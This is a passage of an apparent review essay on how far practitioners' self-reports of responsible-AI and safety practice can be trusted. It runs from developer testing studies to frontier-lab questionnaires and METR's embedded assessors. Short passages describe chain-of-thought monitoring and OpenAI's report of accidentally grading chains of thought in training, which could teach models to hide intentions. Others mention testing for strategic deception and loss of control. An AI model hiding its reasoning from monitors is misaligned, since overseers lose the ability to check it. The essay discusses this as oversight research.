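Self-deception explains at most part of the gap. Developers gave their estimates when they registered a project, so some were partly forecasts, and people who plan to test a lot may run out of time. The plug-in also recorded only the reading and writing of test code inside the editor, so it missed programs being tried out by hand, which developers could reasonably call testing. Developers who had never measured their own time might also have repeated the well-known rule that testing takes half of development time,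 which Beller and colleagues trace to Fred Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*.

The log doesn't contain a single correct figure either. When the researchers added up everyone's hours instead of averaging across projects, the share spent on testing fell from 28% to 11%. Only 378 people supplied 80% of the records, so their habits dominated the total. The researchers then took the heaviest users and sampled the same number of sessions from each, which gave 26%. They prefer the 28% and 26% figures, which seems right for a question about typical developers.

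#### Yes-or-no claims

Surveys of RAI methods seldom cover how many hours a team spends on a method. They mostly cover whether the team uses it, and the same study has two comparisons of that kind.

Some developers said their project had tests written with JUnit, a common testing tool. The plug-in recorded any activity on such tests in only 43% of these projects, but in 73% among the plug-in's heaviest users. Many of the claims that looked false were probably true, because a developer who switched the plug-in on for a week might not have touched the tests that week. Checking responsible-AI claims against records would have the same problem, because a team that tests for bias twice a year would have no record of it in most months.

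The other comparison concerns test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a failing test and then the code that makes it pass. Developers said they worked this way in 574 projects, but the log showed this in only 47, or 8%. (The paper's discussion section gives 12%.) Differing definitions of the term probably explain much of the gap. Some developers told the researchers that they skip a required test run when they already know the result, which the strict definition doesn't allow. Beller and colleagues also note that academics have no agreed formal definition of test-driven development. "Fairness testing" has no agreed formal definition either, so a survey that asks about it without describing it may get equally unreliable answers.

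These developers had installed software that reports how much they test, so they were probably more interested in testing than most. They also knew the software would record what they did. Respondents to an ordinary survey don't have that interest, and no software records their work.

Researchers have nevertheless continued to rely on self-reports because they are much easier to collect. For *A Survey on What Developers Think About Testing*, Straubinger and Fraser (2023) asked 284 people how much of their working day they spent on testing, and took the answers as given. They recruited through Prolific, which also supplied the respondents for *From Expectation to Habit*. They selected people whose profiles listed software skills, then asked 600 of them whether they developed or tested software professionally, were currently working on a software project, and wrote code or tests. Only 284 said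 yes to all three. Some of the other 316 may have been skilled programmers between projects, but a survey that relied on profiles alone would have counted them all as practitioners.

### Whether AI tools save time

Developers can be wrong even about whether a tool helps or hinders them. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes a randomised trial that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran with experienced open-source developers in 2025. AI tools made the developers 19% slower, but they thought the tools had sped them up.

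Developers may misjudge whether an AI tool saved time on a task because they have to compare it with how long the same task would have taken without the tool, which they never observed. A trial solves this problem by comparing work done with AI to similar work done without it. Practitioners face the same difficulty when they answer questions about RAI methods. They can say whether their team ran a fairness toolkit, but to say whether it made the product fairer, they have to imagine the product without it.

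METR (2026) then repeated the experiment with newer AI models. Developers from the original trial now finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

These figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers declined to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study, and Bowley explains that many relied on AI so much that they wouldn't work without it. This non-response distorted the trial's measurements, as it can distort a survey's results. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that more recent models do speed developers up materially and that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

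A developer who said AI saved time was probably wrong in early 2025 and probably right by the end of the year, even though their impression could have been the same both times. METR still describes self-reported speed-ups as potentially "quite unreliable", including the very high ones some developers reported in the later study.

Both comparisons concern general software work, and neither Beller's team nor METR studied RAI methods, so dividing the results of fairness surveys by 1.75 would be a mistake. Remembering whether the team has ever installed Fairlearn is easier than estimating a share of one's time, so answers to that question may be more accurate. But programmers misjudged how much they test code even though they do it every week, and reports of bias testing could also be inaccurate, especially since it is rarer and carries more moral weight.

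For RAI methods, the nearest equivalent is the study by Kaur and colleagues, in which data scientists were confident that they understood explanation charts but missed most of the planted data faults. That study tested beliefs about skill, and nobody seems to have tested reports of routine use in the same way, for example by asking 50 teams whether they test every release for bias and then checking each team's last 10 releases.

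### Fairness libraries in public code

Researchers can study what practitioners do without asking them by using trace data, the records that work leaves behind. Das, Uddin and colleagues searched GitHub, a code-hosting website, for projects that used any of 13 fairness libraries, including AIF360 and Fairlearn (*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, 2025).

Their search in March 2025 found 1,885 candidate repositories (project folders on GitHub). The team then analysed the structure of the code to check whether it called the library's functions. Some repositories only mentioned the library in a comment, loaded it without using it, or used an unrelated library with the same name. After these checks and some further exclusions, 204 repositories remained, about one in nine, so counting search results alone would have greatly overestimated use.

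Of the 204, 144 (71%) used the libraries for learning and exploration, for example in tutorials or comparisons of mitigation methods. The other 60 (29%) applied them to a real problem. Credit approval was among the most common uses, and other projects looked at police stop-and-search, restaurant inspections and which patients would stay in clinical care.

Even the count of 204 repositories is somewhat generous. One repository calls a function from Google's Fairness Indicators that only converts the format of the data, and Das and colleagues acknowledge that this has nothing to do with fairness. Among the 60 real-problem repositories, 83% of the use of bias-detection functions involved basic counts such as the number of false positives. A programmer can compare these counts between groups to look for bias, but they are also part of any ordinary accuracy check. The "real-problem" repositories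 also don't necessarily contain products that anyone used. One contains an audit of a fraud-detection model and is named after an internship.

Other choices made the count too low. The search covered ordinary Python files but not notebooks, which mix code with charts and notes and are where data scientists do much of their exploratory work. The researchers also left out real-problem repositories with only one contributor, which they considered private, but kept single-person learning projects. This rule must have raised the share of learning projects. If it removed 40 repositories, for example, including them would have raised the share of real-problem repositories from 29% to 41% (100 out of 244). The 71% share of learning projects is therefore a better description of this sample than of fairness library use in general.

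The number of repositories in both categories grew over time. But the number of machine-learning projects on GitHub also grew quickly, and Das and colleagues note that they had no baseline for comparison, so fairness libraries may not have become more popular relative to the number of projects.

#### What public code leaves out

None of this shows how often companies use fairness libraries. A bank, for example, keeps the code for its lending model in a private repository, so nobody can tell from GitHub whether it tests the model for bias before each release. The companies with the most valuable models have the most reason to keep their code private, so public projects aren't even roughly representative of commercial ones.

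A search for library names would miss much of the work even inside a company. Deng and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Smith and colleagues in which many fairness specialists had built their own testing pipelines, which may not mention a fairness library such as Fairlearn. Finding code that loads Fairlearn also wouldn't show that anyone read the results or changed the model because of them.

Two other trace studies examine whether fairness tools are maintained. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) counted a tool as active if its code had changed within a year, so correcting one spelling mistake would have been enough, while a finished library that needed no changes would have counted as inactive. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) found that 53% of fairness projects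 went inactive within three years, and that those with ties to industry or other non-academic organisations attracted the most sustained engagement. The paper gives the number of tools as 50, 61 and 62 in different places, so counts from records need checking too. A company that adopts a fairness tool therefore runs a real risk that nobody will maintain it, which may be a better reason to build its own than the ones practitioners usually give interviewers.

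Companies hold the records that would show whether practitioners do what they report. A researcher with access to a company's release system could count how many recent model releases have a stored bias report, and how many of those reports led to a change. Companies have little reason to allow this, particularly if they suspect the counts are low.

### Getting closer to the work

Without such access, researchers can still design studies that depend less on memory and good intentions.

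The easiest improvement is to base the interview on something the participant made. The interviewer can ask to see the team's most recent model card rather than ask whether the team documents its models. They can then ask who filled in each section, when, and what they left blank. Having the document at hand helps the participant remember details and keeps their answers closer to what happened. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed people who had built or reused red-teaming datasets, which would suit this approach well. If an interviewee says a team used AdvBench to test for a wide range of harms, the interviewer can open AdvBench and check what its prompts cover.

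Checking practitioners' accounts against their documents doesn't help much when they choose which document to bring. Most people would bring their best model card, and many employers would forbid them to bring any. An interviewer can reduce the first problem by asking for their latest model card, or the third most recent.

#### Watching people work

Aniche, Treude and Zaidman (2021), in *How Developers Engineer Test Cases*, studied ordinary software testing by having developers record their screens and explain their thoughts while they wrote tests for a short piece of code. The 13 recordings lasted just over eight hours. The researchers identified three strategies, in which developers worked mainly from the documentation, mainly from the code, or without a fixed plan. They then surveyed 72 other developers, describing specific habits and asking how often they did each one. Observing practitioners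 before surveying them would help surveys of RAI methods too, because researchers could describe behaviour they have seen when they write the questions.

Recordings take a lot of effort from participants, and only 13 of the 94 developers who signed up finished. Because the researchers told them to write tests, the recordings show how developers test when asked, but not whether they would have done so in their ordinary work. The study by Balayn and colleagues, in which practitioners thought aloud while exploring hospital data, has the same limitation for fairness toolkits.

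Ethnography, in which a researcher spends weeks or months with a team, can show what people do when no researcher has set them a task. The teams in Passi and Jackson's field study kept no proper record of how they chose metrics, so an interviewer arriving later would have had to rely on the teams' memory. A researcher who is present when a team picks a metric can write down the alternatives it rejected and the reasons it gave.

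Ethnographers can usually study only one or two organisations, and access is hard to get. People may also be more careful while being observed. Deng and colleagues suggest that researchers could join a company's daily work, or that practitioners could study their own work. An insider would see more than a visitor, but would probably need permission to publish, which employers are more likely to give for flattering findings.

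#### Returning to the same people

Several recent papers, including 2024 studies by Halme, Schiff and Lancaster and their colleagues, report that practitioners feel more aware of responsible AI than when they first worked on AI. This comparison depends on how well people remember what they used to think. Someone who now takes fairness seriously may exaggerate how little they knew before, or forget that they ever doubted it.

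Vaast avoided this by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The 2020 interviews recorded what people said at the time. Because the participants were the same, changes in their answers can't come from who agreed to take part, which was the main doubt about comparing Oldfield's survey with Holstein's.

Interviewing the same people twice can also reveal changes that would not show up in surveys of two different groups. Suppose eight of 26 people use a method in the first round and 12 in the second. Four people may have adopted it while nobody stopped, or nine may have adopted it while five gave it up, which would suggest that the method is easy to start and hard to keep using.

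Both rounds still rely on self-reports, and repeating interviews corrects for errors of memory better than for practitioners' wish to look good. Deng and colleagues report that the practitioners in 2023 perceived a broader shift towards treating AI ethics as important. The practitioners may well have been right, but public discussion of AI had also increased a great deal in those three years, so they may have learned which answers sound good.

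### Randomised response

One survey technique deals specifically with that wish by adding randomness to the answers, so nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission.

Suppose researchers want to know how many practitioners have released a model without a bias test their company required. Each respondent flips two coins in private. Anyone who gets two heads (probability 0.25) says yes regardless of the truth, and everyone else answers truthfully.

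If π is the true share and λ is the share who say yes, then

λ = 0.75π + 0.25, and so π = (λ − 0.25) / 0.75

If 40% say yes, the true share is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 20%. With 1,000 respondents, about 250 say yes because of the coins. Of the other 750, 150 say yes because it's true, and 150 / 750 is 20%.

A manager who found out that an employee had said yes would learn only a little. Of the 400 people who say yes, 200 have skipped a required test (the 150 who admitted it and 50 of those who said yes because of their coin tosses). The chance that this employee has skipped a test is therefore 50%, and the employee can always say that the yes was due to the coins.

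The protection comes at the cost of precision. For a direct question that everyone answers truthfully, the variance of the estimate is π(1 − π) / *n*, where *n* is the number of respondents. For the randomised version it is λ(1 − λ) / (0.75² × *n*). With the numbers above:

direct question: 0.20 × 0.80 / *n* = 0.16 / *n*

randomised response: 0.40 × 0.60 / (0.5625 × *n*) ≈ 0.427 / *n*

Researchers need about 2.7 times as many respondents for the randomised question as for a direct one to get the same precision. Asking 300 people directly would give a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, and the randomised version would need 800 people to match it. The difference is larger for rare behaviour. If the true share were 5%, researchers would need about 7.7 times as many respondents.

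Whether randomised response is worthwhile depends on how many people would lie if asked directly. Suppose 20% of practitioners had skipped a test and half of them would deny it. A direct survey would then report 10%, and a larger sample would narrow the margin of error without correcting the bias. With 300 respondents, randomised response would typically be off by about four percentage points, much less than the 10 points lost to lying. But if only one in 10 of those who had skipped a test would deny it, the direct survey would report about 18% and would usually be closer. At this sample size, the two methods are about equally accurate when about 15% would deny it.

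Most studies of RAI practice are too small for the technique to give precise estimates. The surveys that Deng and colleagues reviewed averaged 201 respondents, which would give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so an estimate of 20% would have a range of 11% to 29%. Interview studies averaged 27 people, which would give a margin of about 25 points.

Respondents also have to follow the instructions. Some people who have done nothing wrong dislike saying yes because of a coin toss. If a tenth of those with two heads said no instead, the share of yes answers would fall to 37.5% and the estimate to about 17%. The technique also does not correct the other sources of error. A practitioner who has forgotten the skipped test, or never knew the company required one, will give the same wrong answer with or without the coins.

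It is unclear whether any RAI study has used randomised response. Deng and colleagues don't mention it in their overview of research methods, but they count the 28 surveys together and don't describe how each one asked its questions. The best place to try it would be a large survey (the review includes a few with around 1,000 respondents), on a question with an embarrassing answer, such as whether a team has ever filled in its RAI documents after the product went on sale.

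## Whether the findings hold for frontier labs

Most of the evidence comes from companies that put machine learning into their own products, such as banks, start-ups and makers of school software. Frontier labs train the general-purpose models that many of those companies now build on. It is unclear whether the existing findings apply to these labs, so Deng and colleagues call for studies inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. They suspect that the fast pace and high stakes there may create distinct problems.

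There is little direct evidence on whether these findings hold for frontier labs, and most of it concerns what people at the labs think rather than what they do. The labs should find safety methods easier to use than a hospital's data scientists would, because they employ many of the people who invent the methods and control how they train their models. But they also compete to release models quickly and keep much of their work secret, which could make the usual obstacles worse.

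### Why insiders are hard to reach

Labs have good reasons for some of their secrecy. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An employee who isn't sure which details fall into these categories may find it safest to decline an interview.

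Contracts have also kept people quiet. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then abandoned the practice. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has experts grade nine AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In the index's questionnaire, OpenAI said it has no non-disparagement clauses except mutual ones. Its confidentiality clauses allow reports to regulators but can still restrict public disclosures, which could include interviews that a university researcher wants to publish.

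Frontier AI also has few employers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, count five frontier companies: xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone who falls out with one of them and wants to keep training frontier models has about four other companies to apply to, whereas a data scientist who falls out with a bank has hundreds.

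With so few labs, a short description can identify someone. Suppose a lab has 2,000 technical staff, and a paper quotes "an interpretability researcher who joined in 2024 from a university post". If one in 40 of the staff works on interpretability, that leaves 50 people. If a fifth of those joined in 2024, 10 are left, and if one in 10 of those came from a university post, only one person fits and colleagues can work out who it is.

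Field and colleagues avoided this by describing all 11 current and former lab employees in their study only as research scientists, without naming their companies. But readers can't tell whether the seven current employees worked at five labs or mostly at one, so the study can't show how labs differ.

### What insiders have told researchers

Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them (14%) in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to, and most of the others were academics. The researchers found seven participants through publications, eight through conference workshops, and ten through contacts and recommendations. In interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, they asked participants whether AI would automate AI research, what the risks were, and how companies and governments should respond.

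Twenty of the 25 people interviewed called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. People who worry about this risk have more reason to agree to an interview about it. The share of all 182 who hold this view could be anywhere from 11% to 97%, depending on what the 157 who didn't take part think.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for another of its main results. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to reserve advanced research models increasingly for internal use. In the results section, 20 people gave a clear answer, and only half of them expected labs to keep such models internal. The higher figure may include people who gave mixed answers. Field and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude sort the transcripts into these categories, which makes the difference harder to explain.

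The interviews contain mostly opinions about the future and less about current practice. All the participants from frontier companies did report regular discussions at work about AI that improves itself, and one was impressed that leaders raised the subject on their own. These discussions are evidence that the labs know about the risk, but not that they test for it.

The interviews also suggest academics are a poor substitute for lab staff. Researchers at the labs mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics were more sceptical. Some participants thought lab staff were better informed because they had seen the progress first-hand. Others pointed out that believers are more likely to join a lab, and that labs have a financial incentive to exaggerate. Field and colleagues mention two smaller interview studies, by Owen with eight researchers and by Leibowich and colleagues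 with five, but these focused on bottlenecks and forecasts.

Other researchers have asked what labs should do. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues sent 50 statements to 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society, and 51 responded. Of these, 98% agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, red-team their models and commission outside audits. An employee's agreement doesn't show that their lab follows these practices.

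A 2024 report by Gladstone AI, commissioned by the US State Department, comes closer to describing practice. The firm spoke to more than 200 people, including staff at frontier labs, and some safety staff said they were concerned about the incentives behind their executives' decisions. Their accounts resemble those of responsible-AI staff elsewhere. But these were private conversations with people the firm had chosen, so they don't show how common such concerns were.

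### What companies report about themselves

The Future of Life Institute asks the companies directly about their practices. In summer 2025, it published answers from only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them that winter, and Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called the participation of five companies a win for transparency. Five companies also answered in 2026, including Meta for the first time, but xAI didn't respond. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond either.

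The 2026 questionnaire had 34 questions, mostly multiple choice, and companies could skip any of them. These are some of the answers:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned outside safety tests before release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| State of its safety framework | Implementation in progress | Substantially implemented | Fully implemented | Substantially implemented | None published |
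| Number of technical safety staff | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | 10 or more |

These answers are a poor basis for ranking the companies. OpenAI may have implemented less of its framework than Google DeepMind, or it may have promised more or judged itself more strictly. Companies that chose "substantially implemented" were asked to list what was missing, but Anthropic and Meta left that part of the form blank.

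One of Google DeepMind's answers shows how misleading a multiple-choice response can be. The question was whether the company had released the same version of its latest model that it had used for the final safety tests. Google DeepMind chose the answer that it had made further changes and described them all in the model's documentation. In the comment box, however, it explained that the changes were very minor and that the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't mention them. It considered Gemini 3.0 Pro its last new flagship, and said the full report on that model had more detail. A researcher who counted only the multiple-choice answers would have recorded the changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro as fully documented. (The published table also has Google DeepMind's answer in OpenAI's column, so OpenAI's own answer is missing.)

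Answers can also change quickly. In summer 2025, xAI reported that the people who handle whistleblowers' reports needed management's approval to investigate, and that its policy covered illegal conduct, safety concerns and misleading claims about AI. In the winter answers published by the Future of Life Institute, xAI said these people could investigate independently, but that the policy covered only illegal conduct. The company may have rewritten its policy, or a different employee may have filled in the form.

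Companies have a reason to present themselves well, because the institute publishes their answers and gives them to the experts who grade the companies. Unflattering answers may therefore be more informative. OpenAI, for example, acknowledged that many of its own staff were already using the model before outside testers finished their work. Each of the three questions about internal use got answers from only two of the five companies.

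The questionnaire covers whistleblowing, outside tests, internal use, and safety frameworks and teams. It has no questions about whether a lab measures bias between groups of users or trains its models with differential privacy. The labs' own publications are the main source on those methods, but a lab that publishes nothing about a method may still use it.

### An anonymous survey of staff

A survey of individual employees avoids some of these problems, because their answers don't need a communications department's approval. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit, runs such a survey with Coventry University. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what staff worry about, what stops them from speaking up, and how their companies evaluate concerns. The main part takes about five minutes, and an optional second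 part about 10. Every question is optional, including the one about where the respondent works.

This anonymity makes it hard to keep impostors out. AIWI uses information about how it recruited each respondent, looks for unusual patterns in how people complete the survey, and removes contradictory responses. It also asks about trivial details that only someone at one of these companies would likely know.

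Suppose 200 employees and 20 impostors respond, and the trivia questions exclude 80% of the impostors but also 10% of the employees, who have forgotten the details or never knew them. That leaves 180 employees and four impostors, so the share of impostors falls from 9% to 2%. But former employees would probably pass, and so would current employees who want to make their company look good. AIWI tries to weaken that motive by promising not to compare or rank companies.

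AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" for its survey, but also says it monitors metadata about how respondents complete it. This may be no more sensitive than the time someone spends on each page, but potential whistleblowers are especially likely to notice even a slight inconsistency in privacy promises.

AIWI has promised a report but had posted no results on the survey's page by June 2026. The results could show what kinds of obstacles staff face, but not how common they are, because employees with a grievance have more reason to respond.

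### Assessors inside the labs

Outside organisations have tested frontier models for several years. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes these tests as a way to confirm claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards, or to add evidence. The tests show how a model behaves but reveal much less about how the company works. In 2026, some assessors also began to get access to the company.

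METR, the non-profit whose trials of AI tools came up earlier, ran a pilot project that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents that these companies use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. METR also sent the companies a questionnaire, so the project still relied partly on what they said about themselves.

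The terms were fairly restrictive at first. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post (METR, 2026). Readers can't know whether METR would otherwise have written something different.

#### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

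METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was removed.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had a pilot collaboration in which METR regularly assesses the risks from automated AI research and loss of control. OpenAI's general terms for outside testers give it more say over publication than Anthropic has over METR's reports. Testers can publish freely about tests they run independently on a released model, but they need OpenAI's approval to publish results from pre-release tests. In one such case, METR stated that it had not changed its conclusions in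 response to OpenAI's review.

#### Whether this could replace self-report

An assessor with this access could answer some questions far better than interviews can. For example, if staff say they always run the final safety tests on the version they release, the assessor could compare the test records with the last 40 releases. If the versions matched in 34 of them, the assessor could ask the people involved what happened in the other six. Researchers have rarely been able to check self-reports this way, even at ordinary companies.

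The critics' main concern is independence. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The staffing concern also has some support. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR had chosen not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked capacity.

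SE Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, which at least rule out a veto on publication. The point about authority still seems right, because a bank examiner has legal powers that METR lacks. But authority matters more for stopping a company than for finding out what it does. An assessor doesn't need the power to block releases to count how many went ahead with unfinished tests. Social ties are a bigger problem for fact-finding, since they could affect which records an assessor asks for and how charitably they interpret them.

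Money could have a similar effect. OpenAI listed only METR and two government institutes when asked which outside testers had no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependency on it. It did not list Apollo Research, which had tested GPT-5.5 for strategic deception. Google DeepMind pays its testers but says payment never depends on their conclusions.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, which the paper considered the best of current practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. The paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible. Anthropic's arrangement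 with METR sounds closer to the second level than the first, but that depends on what METR gets to see. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing. The scale is still useful because it treats reliance on self-report as a matter of degree.

Embedded assessors are likely to replace self-report for only some questions at a few companies. METR's work concentrates on severe risks, so it may reveal little about bias or privacy. Companies also choose whether to let assessors in, so the sample is self-selected, as it is in an interview study that relies on volunteers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which got the lowest grades in the 2026 index, didn't even answer the questionnaire.

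### Which findings carry over

Without better evidence from inside frontier labs, the most useful approach is to ask what causes each main finding elsewhere and whether the same cause is present at these labs.

#### Lack of knowledge

Practitioners at most companies lack knowledge because the people who develop safety methods work elsewhere, but this is much less true of the largest labs. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has teams or projects on subjects including interpretability, dangerous-capability evaluation and oversight, and Anthropic gave a similar list. Labs can also pay for knowledge they lack. Deng and colleagues describe companies that failed to involve subject-matter experts because of tight budgets and timelines, whereas Meta reported working with SecureBio, Deloitte and others on biological risks.

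The best argument on the other side is that a company can have experts without the rest of its staff knowing what those experts know. If 150 of a lab's 3,000 technical staff work on safety, 95% of the people who could make a mistake are not safety specialists.

OpenAI has described one such mistake. It monitors its models' chains of thought for misbehaviour and has published research urging developers not to train models on whether that text looks acceptable, because the models might learn to hide their intentions. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of some released models during training. It fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor. OpenAI deserves some credit for finding and publishing the mistake, but the case shows that a lab can warn others about a danger and still not avoid it consistently.

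The labs also differ in their safety staffing. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and Z.ai's safety team of 10 or more people focuses on the immediate safety of its products. Lack of knowledge is probably only a small part of why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind leave some safety work undone, but it could still matter at smaller labs.

#### Lack of time and authority

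At other companies, safety work loses out when the people who set the schedule are rewarded for launches and can overrule the people who look for harms. The best reason to expect something different at frontier labs is that most of them have published safety frameworks, in which they state what they will test for and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. A safety researcher at a lab can point to this public commitment by the company's leaders, while a responsible-AI specialist at an ordinary company often has to persuade each product team separately. Some lab leaders also seem to take the risks seriously.

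Leaders of frontier labs can change their safety commitments or make exceptions to them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approach certain danger levels, in some cases because competitors might not do the same. At OpenAI, leaders can override the internal group that advises on safety. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear whether anyone other than the executives can halt a release. The institute campaigns for stricter safety measures, which may affect its choice of recommendations, but these claims are fairly specific, and the companies could correct them if they were wrong.

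Time for testing also seems short. Two companies told the institute that the longest any outside tester had continuous access to a model before release was between two and three weeks. Practitioners in recent studies by Lancaster and Smith and their colleagues similarly said that deadlines left time only for superficial tests. A lab may spend months on its own tests, though, so a short period for outsiders doesn't prove that it rushed the whole evaluation.

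Computing power may be another constraint. In 10 of the interviews by Field and colleagues, participants described a trade-off between using scarce computing power for research and for serving customers. Safety teams may have to compete with both for the computing power they need.

This finding seems the most likely of the five to hold at frontier labs. Competition between labs is intense, and a safety framework gives safety staff a stronger argument but not necessarily a veto. Embedded assessors may be able to count how often leaders release a model against the advice of safety staff, which would be much better evidence than anything available now.

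#### Methods that don't fit

Practitioners often reject methods because someone else designed them for a different kind of product, but frontier labs can design methods for their own models. The chatbot developer in Holstein and colleagues' study wanted to simulate whole conversations but had no tool for this in 2019. OpenAI now simulates them in its mental-health evaluations, where a simulated user responds to the model and the conversation can develop in different directions.

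Labs also reject methods as unsuitable, and they can have good reasons. The Future of Life Institute asked whether companies deliberately train a model to be good at dangerous tasks, such as cyberattacks, to see how much harm an attacker could do with it. OpenAI said it hadn't done this for GPT-5.5. It doesn't release that model's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so users can't retrain the model freely. OpenAI instead tested a version without the usual refusals. It did use the method for gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. If OpenAI had answered only "no" for GPT-5.5, survey researchers might have counted this as neglect.

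The best argument that poor fit remains a problem is that a general-purpose model has no single use for a method to fit. A bank can say which errors matter in a loan decision, but a lab's model might write poetry, diagnose faults in a power station and screen job applicants on the same day, and the lab often doesn't know how it is being used. Good methods also stop working as models improve. OpenAI introduced its simulated conversations partly because its models had reached the top scores on some earlier tests.

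Poor fit is probably a smaller obstacle when a lab looks for dangerous capabilities, which it can define in advance, than when it looks for harms that depend on how customers use the model. The company that builds the product may be better placed than the lab to find those harms.

#### Missing data

The 2019 interviewees often couldn't measure bias because they didn't know their users' ethnicity or sex. Many tests at frontier labs don't require such data. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, for example, requires difficult questions and experts who can judge the answers, but no information about users. Labs can also see how people use their own chatbots, and they can find out what is in their models' training data, which an application developer usually can't do.

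But a lab that wants to know whether its chatbot gives worse medical advice to some groups has the same problem as the makers of school software. Even with a billion users, it can't compare ethnic groups if it doesn't know anyone's ethnicity. The lab could guess ethnicity from names or writing style, but that would be unreliable and intrusive. It can instead test the model with invented users who differ only in their names, which requires no personal data. This shows whether the name affects the answer, but not whether real users in different groups get equally good advice, because they may ask different questions in different ways.

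Labs also lack data when other companies build on their models, because those companies may hold the records that show who was harmed. Missing data is therefore likely to remain an obstacle to fairness testing at the labs, but it matters less for tests of dangerous capabilities.

#### Weak documentation

Documentation suffers at many companies because the person who writes it gains little from it and nobody else insists on it. Frontier labs have a much more demanding audience, including regulators, journalists, outside evaluators and competitors. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published and updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approach. Several labs also publish long system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what they found. Their documentation is almost certainly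 better than that of the teams that filled in a template after the fact.

On the other hand, an outside audience gives a company a reason to document what looks good. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the institute that they make the final decision about what their published documents include on outside tests. Some of the new frameworks also lack measurable thresholds or don't make clear who decides, and a reader would need those details to check whether a company has kept its word.

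METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* gives some idea of how much a public document can leave out. METR reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February 2026. METR had access to five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. The questions don't show that the report was bad, since careful reviewers always have some, but other readers had neither the removed passages nor the answers.

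Internal documentation is harder to assess. A lab could publish a 200-page system card and still keep records as poor as those Passi and Jackson found, because the people who write for the public may not be the ones who document training runs. An assessor with access to the lab's internal systems could check by picking a few decisions from a recent training run and seeing whether the records show who made them and why.
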